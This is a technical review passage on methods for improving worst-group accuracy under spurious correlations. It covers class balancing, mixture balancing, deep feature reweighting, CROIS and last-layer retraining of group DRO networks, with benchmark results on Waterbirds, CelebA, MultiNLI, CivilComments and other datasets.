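LaBonte and colleagues studied the effects of class balancing without tuning the training or stopping it early. They fine-tuned ConvNeXt-V2 Base, a convolutional image network with 88 million parameters, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT on CivilComments. All runs used a learning rate of 0.00001, a batch size of 32 and the usual weak weight decay of 0.0001. They trained for 100 epochs on Waterbirds, reaching an average training loss of about 0.0001, and for 20 epochs on the other two datasets, reaching about 0.001. Training on CelebA took about three times as many steps as usual.

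LaBonte and colleagues found that on CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy under class resampling and loss weighting first rose and then fell steeply, which they call catastrophic collapse. By the end of training, both methods were no better than ERM. Accuracy did not collapse under class subsampling. The same pattern appeared on CelebA with two image networks, ResNet and Swin Transformer.

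An earlier study by some of the same researchers gives an idea of the size of the effect. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) trained ResNet-50 and BERT with class resampling and no early stopping. Worst-group accuracy was 67.2% on CelebA and 61.4% on CivilComments, compared with 76.8% and 78.9% in early-stopped runs by other teams. The CelebA gap is uncertain because the early-stopped score has a standard deviation of 7.7 points, but the 17.5-point gap on CivilComments is far larger than the variation between runs.

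Under class resampling on CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy is higher early in training and then collapses. This matters for methods such as Just Train Twice, which assume that it starts low and improves.

LaBonte and colleagues believe the network overfits to the minority group within the minority class, such as blond men. Class resampling draws each photo of a blond person 5.7 times as often as each photo of a non-blond person, and each toxic comment 7.8 times as often as each non-toxic one. If an epoch has as many draws as the training set has examples, each photo of a blond man appears about 67 times in 20 epochs.

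This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Class resampling repeats blond women as often as blond men, but the network can learn to recognise blond women from 22,880 varied examples, helped by the association between blond hair and gender, whereas it can memorise the 1,387 blond men. On CivilComments, the corresponding group is toxic comments that mention no identity. It has 12,731 examples and makes up 42% of its class, so it is not small. Repetition alone can't be the cause either, since class resampling on Waterbirds presents each waterbird about 215 times over 100 epochs without a collapse.

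A related explanation for why the reweighted networks ended no better than ERM is that the effect of the weights fades during training, as it does in linear classifiers. A class weight of 5.7 shifts the margin by only $\log 5.7 \approx 1.7$, while a loss of 0.001 corresponds to a margin of about 6.9, so most of the effect would have faded by the end of the CelebA runs. However, a pretrained network doesn't satisfy the conditions of the theorems about this fading.

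Hill and colleagues later balanced groups instead of classes, using ResNet-50 and BERT, and saw the same collapse under resampling and loss weighting on CelebA and CivilComments. Loss weighting also led to collapse on MultiNLI, where the classes are already balanced but the groups are not, and performance declined mildly on Waterbirds. They repaired a collapsed CelebA network by refitting only its last layer on class-balanced data, so the damage seems to be mostly in that layer and not in the features.

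### Mixture balancing

LaBonte and colleagues proposed a compromise that uses more of the larger class than subsampling does but repeats the smaller class less than resampling does. Mixture balancing has three steps:

1. Choose a class ratio between 1:1 and the ratio in the original data.
2. Discard random examples from the larger class, once, until the classes have this ratio.
3. Train on what is left, with class resampling, so that each mini-batch contains both classes equally often on average.

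A 1:1 ratio of majority-class to minority-class examples gives class subsampling, and the original ratio gives class resampling. On Waterbirds, a 2:1 ratio keeps all 1,113 waterbirds and 2,226 landbirds, and about 111 of those landbirds are on water. Training then draws each waterbird twice as often as each landbird, instead of 3.3 times as often. On CivilComments, a 3:1 ratio keeps about 91,500 of the 238,523 non-toxic comments, and training draws each toxic comment 3 times as often as each non-toxic one, instead of 7.8 times as often.

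These were the best ratios on the two datasets. They gave worst-group accuracies of 81.1% on Waterbirds and 77.6% on CivilComments, higher than any other balancing method. On CelebA, mixture balancing reduced the collapse but did not beat class subsampling.

The improvement on Waterbirds is small, since plain class resampling reached 79.9%. The scores are averages over three runs, and the 2023 study reported a standard deviation of 3.4 points for class resampling on this dataset. Idrissi and colleagues' tuned ERM also scored higher on both image datasets (85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA), although it used an older network. Tuning with group labels can evidently matter more than the choice of balancing method.

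LaBonte and colleagues tested whether the first step was necessary by training on all the data and changing only the sampling, so that mini-batches had a class ratio such as 2:1. This did worse because it corrects only part of the class imbalance.

Practitioners can choose the ratio without group labels, since selecting by the lowest per-class accuracy gave the same methods as selecting by worst-group accuracy on these datasets. LaBonte and colleagues also tried another team's score for validation without group labels. It gave the same methods on CelebA and CivilComments, but on Waterbirds it led to plain resampling and a loss of 1.2 points.

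The success of per-class accuracy is somewhat surprising on CelebA, where blond men make up only 6% of the blond people in the validation set. If accuracy on blond men fell by 50 points and nothing else changed, accuracy on the blond class would fall by 3 points. Per-class accuracy probably works because methods that do badly on blond men also do worse on blond women. It may not reveal harm that a method does only to a small group.

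### Two opposite recommendations on class subsampling

Idrissi and colleagues advise against class subsampling because it may randomly leave out most examples of the worst group. LaBonte and colleagues consider the method effective unless the larger class contains a small minority group.

The two studies disagree partly because they stopped training at different points. Idrissi and colleagues tuned with group labels, which let them stop class resampling near its peak, before most of its decline. Its best runs stopped after an average of 19 of 60 epochs on CelebA and 109 of 360 on Waterbirds, compared with 41 and 320 for class subsampling. LaBonte and colleagues used one fixed set of hyperparameters and measured class resampling after the collapse. On CelebA, class resampling led by 3.0 points in the first study, while class subsampling won in the second.

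Class resampling is also hard to tune. In Idrissi and colleagues' search on CivilComments, its five best settings scored between 52.6% and 68.3%, a range of 15.7 points, compared with 0.9 points for ERM. A practitioner without group labels would be unlikely to find the best of the 50 settings.

Early stopping can't explain everything, however. Among Idrissi and colleagues' weakly regularised networks, class resampling still averaged 69.7%, compared with 61.1% for class subsampling.

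In the tuned results, more than 60% of that lead comes from CivilComments, where class subsampling scored only 51.2% and group subsampling scored 71.8%. Class subsampling keeps every toxic comment and about 11,600 non-toxic comments that mention an identity. Group subsampling keeps 12,731 comments from each of the four groups, which gives a training set of similar size and proportions. Lost examples can hardly account for the 20-point difference, so Idrissi and colleagues' explanation doesn't fit this dataset. The low score remains unexplained, and LaBonte and colleagues report no such failure on CivilComments.

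Without that result, the evidence against class subsampling is a modest loss on Waterbirds, as expected from the group counts; a difference on CelebA within the variation between runs; and a loss on MultiNLI, where the method discards almost no data. LaBonte and colleagues' rule fits these results better. But applying it requires knowing whether the larger class contains a small group, which we don't know without group labels. Comparing the methods by per-class validation accuracy avoids the need to know this.

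### Balancing and model size

The choice of balancing method also affects whether larger networks do better on the worst group. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2, from 3.4 to 88 million parameters, and five sizes of BERT, from 4.4 to 109 million. With suitable class balancing, larger networks generally did better, by up to 12 points among networks that fitted all their training data and up to 40 points among those that did not, which included every size of BERT on MultiNLI. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, worst-group accuracy stayed level or fell as the networks grew, most severely on CivilComments. Average training accuracy rose with size in every case.

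Zhang (2025), a co-author of the study, reports in the master's thesis *Group Robustness under the Microscope* that with mixture balancing on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 69.2% for the smallest ConvNeXt-V2 to 81.1% for the largest. Scaling up without class balancing could lower worst-group accuracy by more than 10 points.

These results qualify the earlier finding by Sagawa and colleagues that overparameterised networks do worse on minority groups. On Waterbirds and CelebA, worst-group accuracy kept improving as networks grew well beyond the size needed to fit all their training data, and on CivilComments it fell only slightly after that point. Pretraining may explain part of the difference, since much of the earlier work trained small networks from scratch. But Sagawa and colleagues also found that group subsampling reversed the harmful effect of size, so both studies indicate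 that the effect of size depends on how the data are balanced.

LaBonte and colleagues also repeated a 2021 experiment by Pham and colleagues. The original experiment fine-tuned pretrained ResNets of different sizes without class balancing and found that using larger models did no harm. With class balancing, larger ResNets had a clear advantage on Waterbirds. On CelebA, balancing raised worst-group accuracy at every size but did not change the trend with size, unlike with ConvNeXt-V2.

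### Differences that remain within classes

Even with the best class-balancing method for each dataset, groups within the same class still differ in how the network represents them. LaBonte and colleagues computed the covariance matrix of each group's last-layer features, using smaller versions of ConvNeXt-V2 and BERT. The largest eigenvalue $\lambda_1$ of this matrix is the variance in the direction in which the group's features vary most. For each class $y$, they compared the minority and majority group by the ratio

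$$\rho^{(y)} = \frac{\lambda_1(\text{minority group of } y)}{\lambda_1(\text{majority group of } y)}.$$

The ratio was at least 1 for every class on all four datasets, except in one run on CelebA. Minority groups therefore have more scattered features than majority groups with the same label, which could make it harder for a single linear layer to classify them correctly.

In 9 of 12 runs, the class with the highest ratio also had the largest accuracy gap between its groups. This held in all three runs on CelebA and all three on CivilComments, but in only one of three on MultiNLI. With two classes, half of the runs would match by chance. LaBonte and colleagues did not test whether reducing the scatter raises accuracy, so the scatter may result from having few minority examples to learn from and not be a separate cause of the errors.

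## Retraining the last layer on group-balanced data

Class balancing leaves accuracy gaps between groups with the same label. These gaps could come from the network's features or from the last layer, which uses those features to make predictions. In a paper released in 2022 and published in 2023, Kirichenko and colleagues argue that the last layer causes most of the problem. They found that ERM networks usually learn good core features even when their predictions follow the spurious attribute. If so, training a new linear classifier on top of an ERM network should achieve much of what group DRO achieves by training the whole network.

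### Core features in ERM networks

To measure what ERM learns, Kirichenko and colleagues built versions of Waterbirds in which the background matches the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images, and another version in which every bird appears on plain grey. They trained a ResNet-50 on each version, then tested it on ordinary images and on the same birds against grey. The worst-group accuracies were:

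| Training data | Ordinary test images | Grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

With a 100% correlation, the training data contained no birds on the wrong background. The network classified only 38.4% of the worst group correctly, but 94% once the backgrounds were removed, almost the same as the network trained on balanced backgrounds. The network had therefore learned to recognise the birds, but the background usually had more influence on its predictions. The 75.2% in the last row has a different cause. That network was trained on images without backgrounds, so it could not have learned to ignore them.

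Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the last layer roughly adds the evidence from the bird and the background, so a network's score for an image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Suppose a waterbird contributes 2 to the score for "waterbird" and a land background contributes −3. The total is −1, so the network gets the image wrong. If a new last layer changed the background's contribution to −1, the total would be 1 and the network would get the image right, with no change to the features.

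The same pattern appeared when the network had to predict the background and the bird was the spurious attribute. With a 100% correlation between bird and background, worst-group accuracy was 36.1% on ordinary images and 92.7% on backgrounds without birds.

Pretraining on ImageNet had already taught these networks to recognise birds, so Kirichenko and colleagues also trained small networks from random weights on a set of artificial images called Dominoes. The top half of each image shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the spurious attribute. The bottom half contains the core feature, which is harder to learn: a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. They fitted logistic regression to the network's features on group-balanced data and measured how well it predicted the core label. They did not test the network by blanking out the top half, because an empty half resembles a 1 more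 than a 0.

With correlations of 95% and 99%, the recovered accuracy almost matched that of a network trained on the bottom halves alone. With a 100% correlation, the original networks scored 0% on the worst group, but logistic regression still did well on the digits and the clothes.

However, logistic regression can also succeed with features learned for some other purpose. As a control, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the top halves only and refitted the last layer in the same way. These networks reached 92.5% on the digits, 92.1% on the clothes and 61.4% on the vehicles. At correlations of 95% and 99%, the main networks did better than the controls on all three. At a correlation of 100%, they did clearly better only on the digits, where they reached 99%.

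ERM therefore learned the core feature in these experiments as long as a few training examples broke the correlation. The evidence that it learns the core feature is weaker when no examples do, especially if the core feature is much more complex than the spurious one. All four benchmarks contain some examples that break the correlation.

### The DFR procedure

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) uses the same refitting step to build a classifier:

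1. Train a network with ERM on all the training data, without group labels or early stopping.
2. Run the held-out examples through the network, save their feature vectors, and standardise each feature to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.
3. Keep every held-out example from the smallest group, and draw the same number at random from each of the other groups.
4. Discard the old last layer and fit logistic regression with an L1 penalty to this balanced subset.
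5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with new random draws, ten times in all, and average the weights.

For two classes with labels $y_i = \pm 1$ and standardised features $z_i$, step 4 minimises

$$\lVert w \rVert_1 + C \sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot z_i + b)}\right),$$

where $\lVert w \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. In a balanced subset, the spurious attribute alone does not help predict the label. Weights on background features therefore do little to reduce the loss, and the L1 penalty can set them to exactly zero. A smaller $C$ makes the penalty relatively stronger. Kirichenko and colleagues tried seven values from 0.01 to 1, and this is the only setting that DFR tunes when it refits on validation data.

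Because the classifiers are linear, averaging their weights is the same as averaging their scores, and the result is still a single linear layer. Averaging also uses more of the data. On CelebA, a balanced subset contains all 182 blond men in the validation set but only 182 of the 8,535 non-blond women, and each new draw selects a different sample of these women.

In CivilComments, a comment can belong to several groups, so DFR treats it as a member of the smallest one when balancing the data.

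Refitting is fast because the features need to be computed only once. Kirichenko and colleagues could refit the last layer on 1.2 million images in minutes with a single graphics processor.

### DFR against group DRO

The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations in parentheses where Kirichenko and colleagues report them. Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA) is a 2022 method that uses the validation labels to predict the groups of the training examples, then uses those predictions to train a robust classifier.

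| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 74.9 (2.4) | 46.9 (2.8) | 65.9 (0.3) | 55.6 (0.6) |
| DFR | validation | 92.9 (0.2) | 88.3 (1.1) | 74.7 (0.7) | 70.1 (0.8) |
| SSA | validation | 89.0 (0.6) | 89.8 (1.3) | 76.6 (0.7) | 69.9 (2.0) |
| Group DRO | training and validation | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

Averaged over the four datasets, worst-group accuracy is 81.5% for DFR, 82.0% for group DRO, and 60.8% for ERM. DFR beats group DRO by 1.5 points on Waterbirds and 0.2 on CivilComments, but trails it by 0.6 on CelebA and 3.0 on MultiNLI. Both methods lower average accuracy somewhat. On Waterbirds, it falls from 98.1% with ERM to 94.2% with DFR and 93.5% with group DRO.

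The group DRO scores have no error bars because Kirichenko and colleagues took them from earlier papers. Three are the tuned results from Sagawa and colleagues (2019). Only the MultiNLI difference is large relative to the standard deviation in that study, at about twice its size.

All four scores also appear in *Just Train Twice* (2021), which reports that group DRO minimised the largest loss over four groups on CivilComments but was scored on 16, because it can't handle overlapping groups. If DFR's evaluation followed the protocol that Kirichenko and colleagues describe, DFR had the advantage of balancing its data to account for the 16 groups. The near-tie on CivilComments is therefore weak evidence that DFR matches group DRO. *Just Train Twice* also reports that balancing only the labels was comparable to group DRO on this dataset.

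A more important difference is that DFR fits its last layer to the validation set, which group DRO uses only for tuning. On Waterbirds, this gives DFR 133 images per group, or 532 in total. Group DRO trains on only 56 images of the smallest group, waterbirds on land, and DFR's feature extractor is trained on those 56 as well. On CelebA and MultiNLI, the validation set has fewer examples of the smallest group than the training set (182 compared with 1,387 on CelebA, and 613 compared with 1,521 on MultiNLI). DFR's largest lead over group DRO is on Waterbirds, the only one of the three datasets where the validation set has more examples of the smallest group.

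SSA is a fairer comparison because it uses the same group labels as DFR. DFR is 3.9 points ahead on Waterbirds, while SSA is 1.5 ahead on CelebA and 1.9 ahead on MultiNLI. Their averages are almost equal, but SSA trains additional networks.

### Refitting on the training data

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested two variants of DFR that use the same information as group DRO. Both draw the balanced subset from the training set and use the validation labels only for tuning. The second also trains the feature extractor without the minority groups, so the network is first trained on these examples when the last layer is refitted.

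| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFR on validation data | 92.9 (0.2) | 88.3 (1.1) | 74.7 (0.7) | 70.1 (0.8) |
| DFR on training data | 90.2 (0.8) | 80.7 (2.4) | 71.5 (0.6) | 58.0 (1.3) |
| DFR on training data, minority groups withheld | 89.9 (0.6) | 89.0 (1.1) | 73.0 (0.6) | 66.5 (0.7) |
| ERM, minority groups withheld | 31.9 (3.6) | 21.7 (3.2) | 66.0 (1.6) | 8.4 (4.9) |
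| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

Withholding the minority groups raised DFR's worst-group accuracy by 8.3 points on CelebA, 1.5 on MultiNLI and 8.5 on CivilComments. On Waterbirds the score was 0.3 points lower, well within the variation between runs, although Kirichenko and colleagues state that withholding them helped on every dataset.

A feature extractor works better when it has never seen a minority example, because an ERM network can memorise individual minority examples during training. The features of those examples then partly reflect what the network memorised, while the features of new minority examples do not. If the last layer is refitted on the memorised examples, the feature distribution therefore changes at test time. If the extractor has seen neither the minority examples used for refitting nor those in the test set, the features of both follow the same distribution.

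Kirichenko and colleagues checked this on Waterbirds by plotting the features along their two main directions of variation. The minority groups' features shifted between the refitting data and the test data when the extractor had trained on those groups, but not when the groups had been withheld. Yet Waterbirds is the one dataset where withholding them did not improve accuracy. Withholding the only 240 images that break the correlation may have made the features worse and cancelled out the benefit.

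Nguyen and colleagues provide more direct evidence of memorisation. They trained a network with ERM on 70% of the Waterbirds training set and held out the rest. The network correctly classified all 38 waterbirds on land that it had trained on, but only 8 of the 18 held out. The gap was smaller on CelebA, where the network hadn't fitted most of the blond men in its training data. It correctly classified 46.3% of the blond men it had trained on and 35.5% of the others.

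When DFR uses the same information as group DRO, its better variant still matches group DRO on CelebA but is 1.5 points behind on Waterbirds. The gap is larger on the text datasets, at 4.7 points on MultiNLI and 3.4 on CivilComments. DFR therefore needs to fit parameters to extra labelled data to tie with group DRO on CivilComments, but not on CelebA.

### The penalty, the refits and the choice of layers

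On Waterbirds, DFR fits 2,048 weights to 532 images. With more features than examples, a linear classifier can usually fit the data perfectly by relying on accidental patterns, and the L1 penalty limits this. Without the penalty, DFR's worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA, which would put it behind group DRO on both datasets.

Averaging several refits helped most on CelebA, where a single refit scored 85% and the average of three scored 88.6%. Adding more refits made little difference. Averaging helped less on Waterbirds, probably because each draw already includes all the waterbirds in the validation set and more than a quarter of the landbirds.

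Kirichenko and colleagues also reinitialised and retrained larger parts of the network on the balanced validation data:

| Retrained part | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 93.1 (0.2) | 88.3 (0.5) |
| Last two layers | 93.1 (0.5) | 87.2 (0.9) |
| Last block | 90.7 (0.4) | 83.0 (0.9) |
| All layers | 35.6 (0.1) | 77.8 (0.1) |

Retraining more layers lowers accuracy because more parameters must be fit to a few hundred images. But the last row exaggerates the advantage of retraining only the last layer, because a network that starts from random weights is unlikely to learn useful features from so few images. In a fairer test, Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned an entire ImageNet-pretrained network on the balanced validation set, without using the training set. It reached 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA, within four points of DFR on both. Any method that fits a pretrained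 network to the same balanced data can therefore achieve much of DFR's gain over ERM, though DFR does better because it also learns features from the training set.

DFR is much less sensitive than group DRO to how the network was trained. Across eight combinations of settings on Waterbirds, the ERM network's worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5%, while DFR's ranged from 88.0% to 93.1%. The lowest ERM accuracy came from a network trained with stronger weight decay, and refitting that network's last layer raised it to 88.0%. Across four combinations on CelebA, DFR's worst-group accuracy ranged from 85.6% to 88.3%.

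### Backgrounds and textures on ImageNet

The benchmarks contain deliberately chosen or constructed correlations, so Kirichenko and colleagues also tried DFR on biases that networks pick up from ImageNet itself. To test reliance on backgrounds, they used ImageNet-9, which groups ImageNet images into nine broad classes, and refitted the last layer on images that place each object on a random background. On such images, the share of predictions that matched the background's class instead of the object's fell from 14.8% to 11.2%.

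Networks trained on ImageNet also tend to rely on texture more than shape. When the two conflict, a standard ResNet-50 follows the shape in 21.4% of its decisions. Refitting the last layer on Stylized ImageNet, a version of the dataset with altered textures, raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on the same images raised it to 81.4%. Refitting the last layer also reduced accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images from 76.0% to 65.1%. Kirichenko and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest preference for shape still requires retraining the whole network.

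### Earlier retraining for rare classes

Refitting only the classifier predates DFR. *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Kang, Xie and colleagues, 2019) used it for datasets in which some classes are very rare. In their version of ImageNet, the 1,000 classes have between 5 and 1,280 training images each. They trained a network on the original, imbalanced data, then froze its features and retrained the classifier with class resampling, a method they call classifier retraining (cRT).

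Overall accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 44.4% to 49.5%. Accuracy rose from 7.7% to 27.0% for classes with fewer than 20 training images, but fell from 65.9% to 61.5% for those with more than 100. Training the whole network with class resampling from the start gave 45.1% overall. As with DFR, retraining more layers lowered accuracy, to 48.9% for the last block plus the classifier and 46.3% for the whole network at the standard learning rate. Kang and colleagues concluded that class imbalance might not prevent a network from learning good features.

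*A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) finds that balanced retraining improves accuracy on rare classes even when the first stage uses a loss that already accounts for class frequencies.

*Overparameterisation and worst-case generalisation* (Menon, Rawat and Kumar, 2021) showed that two corrections for small groups can improve performance on the worst group after training: retraining the last layer, or changing the score at which the classifier switches from one class to another. Menon and colleagues retrained the layer on part of the training data, whereas DFR normally uses held-out data.

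Kirichenko and colleagues compared DFR with the methods for rare classes and with intermediate versions. One of Kang and colleagues' methods, learnable weight scaling, keeps the old last layer and only multiplies each class's weights by a constant. The worst-group accuracies were:

| Method | Data for the last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learnable weight scaling | training | 40.0 (8.1) | 35.6 (14.4) |
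| cRT (class resampling) | training | 74.5 (1.5) | 52.9 (6.0) |
| Group resampling | training | 76.5 (1.2) | 56.1 (4.8) |
| Group resampling | validation | 89.2 (1.0) | 67.7 (2.1) |
| DFR (group subsampling) | training | 90.2 (0.8) | 80.7 (2.4) |
| DFR (group subsampling) | validation | 92.9 (0.2) | 88.3 (1.1) |

Scaling fails because it can make the network favour one class over another but cannot change how much the network relies on the bird relative to the background. With group resampling, switching from training data to held-out validation data added 12.7 points on Waterbirds and 11.6 on CelebA.

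Kirichenko and colleagues also conclude that subsampling is much better than resampling, but the evidence for this third conclusion is less solid. On CelebA's validation data the gap is 20.6 points, but DFR also adds the L1 penalty, the averaging and a different training procedure, while the resampled layers were trained for only ten epochs. Removing the penalty or the averaging lowers DFR's score by only two or three points, so neither explains the gap by itself. But when Nguyen and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ERM network on held-out data, subsampling was only 1.1 points ahead of reweighting on CelebA. Much of the 20.6-point gap may therefore come from how the layers were trained.

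### Group DRO on the last layer only

At the same time as DFR, Nguyen and colleagues developed a similar method called classifier retraining on independent splits (CROIS). It randomly splits the training set in two and trains a network with ERM on one part, which needs no group labels. It then retrains the last layer on the other part, using group DRO instead of subsampling. The main hyperparameter is the fraction $p$ of the data reserved for the last layer.

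With $p = 30\%$ and otherwise standard settings, CROIS reached worst-group accuracies of 89.6% on Waterbirds, 90.6% on CelebA, 77.9% on MultiNLI and 68.6% on CivilComments. Group DRO on the whole network and the full training set scored 86.0%, 88.3%, 77.7% and 70.5%, in the same order. This version of group DRO lacks the adjustment for group size. With the adjustment, CROIS's lead on Waterbirds disappeared, as group DRO reached 90.5% and CROIS 90.3%. CROIS roughly matched group DRO with group labels for less than a third of the training data, although both methods also used validation labels for tuning.

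Nguyen and colleagues' method needed separate data for retraining the last layer. When they reused the feature extractor's training data, worst-group accuracy was only 75.2% on Waterbirds, 69.2% on CelebA and 67.9% on MultiNLI. One reason is that examples the network has already memorised have almost no loss, so group DRO has little to correct. DFR reached 90.2% on Waterbirds despite reusing the training data, so how much reuse lowers accuracy also depends on the retraining method.

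CROIS can instead take all its group labels from the validation set, using half for retraining and half for model selection. This gave 90.9% on Waterbirds, 88.5% on CelebA, 77.4% on MultiNLI and 70.3% on CivilComments. With only 5% of the validation set, CROIS still reached 87.8% on Waterbirds and 87.3% on CelebA, though it needed extra tuning. On Waterbirds, that 5% contains just seven examples of the smallest group.

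Nguyen and colleagues also compared ways of using the reserved 30% of the training data, always starting from an ERM network:

| Retraining on the reserved data | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer, reweighting | 87.1% | 85.0% | 67.0% | 56.4% |
| Last layer, subsampling | 81.1% | 86.1% | 64.0% | 59.3% |
| Last layer, group DRO | 90.2% | 90.4% | 78.0% | 69.1% |
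| Whole network, group DRO | 79.8% | 78.3% | 75.1% | 69.1% |

Group DRO did better when it trained only the last layer than when it trained the whole network on three of the four datasets, even though Nguyen and colleagues tuned the regularisation only for the whole network. A single layer has fewer parameters to memorise small groups with. Subsampling did poorly on Waterbirds, where it leaves only 18 images per group.

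In the MultiNLI column, group DRO leads reweighting by 11 points, about as much as it leads group resampling in the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, but here both methods use the same frozen features, so better features can't explain the lead. The lead doesn't require changing the weights during training either, because the loss of a last layer is convex, and for convex losses some set of constant weights leads to the same solution as group DRO. Equal weights may be the wrong constants for MultiNLI. Hill and colleagues also note that balancing groups uniformly doesn't always give the highest worst-group accuracy, though it often comes close.

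This argument assumes that training finds the best last layer for each objective, and these runs may not have found it. DFR gives every group equal influence and still reached 74.7% on MultiNLI, 10.7 points more than subsampling in the table. DFR used different held-out data, a tuned L1 penalty and the average of ten refits. When the last layer is fitted this way, group DRO leads by at most about three points on MultiNLI, so poorly fitted layers may explain more of the 11 points than unequal weights do.

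## Retraining the last layer of group DRO models

An ERM network with a retrained last layer performs nearly as well as a group DRO network, but group DRO may still learn better features. If it does, a group DRO network should outperform the ERM network again once its own last layer is retrained in the same way. Izmailov and colleagues made this comparison in 2022, and it remains the most direct evidence on where group DRO's gain comes from.

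### Separating the features from the last layer

Izmailov and colleagues trained networks with ERM, class resampling, group resampling and group DRO. They then trained a new last layer for each network on group-balanced samples from the same validation set, using DFR, the refitting procedure of Kirichenko and colleagues. The new layers share their data and fitting procedure, so any remaining difference between the networks should come from their features.

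Let $A$ be a network's worst-group accuracy as trained, and $R$ its worst-group accuracy after refitting. Group DRO's lead over ERM then splits into two parts:

$$A_{\text{DRO}} - A_{\text{ERM}} = \underbrace{(R_{\text{DRO}} - R_{\text{ERM}})}_{\text{features}} + \underbrace{(R_{\text{ERM}} - A_{\text{ERM}}) - (R_{\text{DRO}} - A_{\text{DRO}})}_{\text{last layer}}$$

The last-layer part is the amount by which ERM gains more from the refit than group DRO does.

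The ERM and resampling runs used standard settings, without tuning for the worst group. For group DRO, Izmailov and colleagues searched over the learning rate, the weight decay and the adjustment for group size, and kept the run and epoch with the best worst-group validation accuracy. This tuning favours group DRO in comparisons made before refitting. But they chose the run by the accuracy of the whole network, so another group DRO run may have had better features.

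Besides the four standard benchmarks, the study includes two datasets whose images look nothing like ImageNet photographs. FMOW contains satellite images of 62 types of building or land use. Its groups are five world regions, so worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any region. CXR-14 contains chest X-rays.

### Results on six datasets

The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent for ERM and early-stopped group DRO. Chest X-rays are missing because group DRO could not run on them.

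| Dataset | ERM | ERM, refitted | Group DRO | Group DRO, refitted | Group DRO's lead before | Lead after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.9 | 91.1 | 90.7 | 89.9 | 21.8 | −1.2 |
| CelebA | 44.0 | 89.4 | 90.6 | 91.1 | 46.6 | 1.7 |
| FMOW | 31.4 | 41.6 | 33.1 | 42.5 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| MultiNLI | 67.5 | 72.6 | 73.5 | 73.3 | 6.0 | 0.7 |
| CivilComments | 61.0 | 78.8 | 80.4 | 77.3 | 19.4 | −1.5 |

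On average over the five datasets, group DRO leads ERM by 19.1 points before last-layer retraining and by 0.1 after. On Waterbirds, the last layer adds 23.0 points to the lead and the features reduce it by 1.2. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that group DRO does better mainly because it weights the features better, and that it represents the core feature about as well as ERM does.

The two resampling methods gave the same result. After refitting, no method beat ERM by more than 1.7 points on any dataset. Group DRO had that 1.7-point lead on CelebA. The lead is about three standard errors, with three runs per method, so group DRO may have learned slightly better features there. The group DRO results on FMOW, MultiNLI and CivilComments have no standard deviations, so differences of a point on those datasets mean little.

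Chest X-rays are an exception. The task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the spurious attribute is a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The training images have no drain labels, which rules out group DRO and group resampling. The data also contain no known healthy patients with a drain, so they can't be balanced to break the correlation. Izmailov and colleagues therefore refitted the last layer on all the validation images.

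They measured the result by AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random sick patient higher than a random healthy one, and reported the lower of the values for patients with and without a drain. Refitting raised it from 68.8% to 71.6% for ERM and from 71.3% to 72.5% for class resampling. Every patient with a drain is sick, so using the drain doesn't cause errors in another group, unlike using the background on Waterbirds. The hard part is recognising the disease when there is no drain. The small gains from refitting are therefore weak evidence about group DRO's features.

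### Early stopping and weight decay

Refitting did not improve the best group DRO runs, except on FMOW, where the validation and test images are more recent than the training images and the new layer could adapt to the change. Networks from the end of training were different:

| Group DRO | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-stopped | 90.7 | 90.6 | 73.5 | 80.4 |
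| Early-stopped, refitted | 89.9 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 77.3 |
| End of training | 68.5 | 66.3 | 70.1 | 70.6 |
| End of training, refitted | 88.2 | 90.4 | 71.8 | 80.2 |

By the end of training on Waterbirds, group DRO had lost 22.2 points of worst-group accuracy and was no better than ERM. Retraining the last layer recovered 19.7 of those points. The same happened on CelebA and CivilComments, so most of the damage from overtraining is in the last layer.

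Longer training can also make the features somewhat worse, though. On Waterbirds, the refitted accuracy of group DRO also declined as training went on, but more slowly. On CelebA, networks trained to the end with group resampling reached 85.4% after refitting, compared with 89.8% for early-stopped ones. ERM was more stable. On every dataset, its refitted accuracy was close to its best after five epochs and stayed there, even where the original network's accuracy fell.

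Weight decay showed a similar pattern. Without it, ERM on CelebA had the lowest worst-group accuracy of all the settings, about 5 points below the best, but the highest after refitting. On MultiNLI, where the optimiser requires larger values, a weight decay of 1 lowered accuracy from 66.1% to 63.2% but raised refitted accuracy from 73.8% to 74.6%. A weight decay of 10 ruined the features, and accuracy after refitting was 39.9%. FMOW was the only one of the four image datasets where some weight decay seemed to help the features.

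These runs used ERM, but they suggest why group DRO depends heavily on regularisation. Strong weight decay and early stopping probably keep its last layer from coming to rely on the spurious attribute again, and retraining that layer makes much of this regularisation unnecessary.

### Pretraining and architecture

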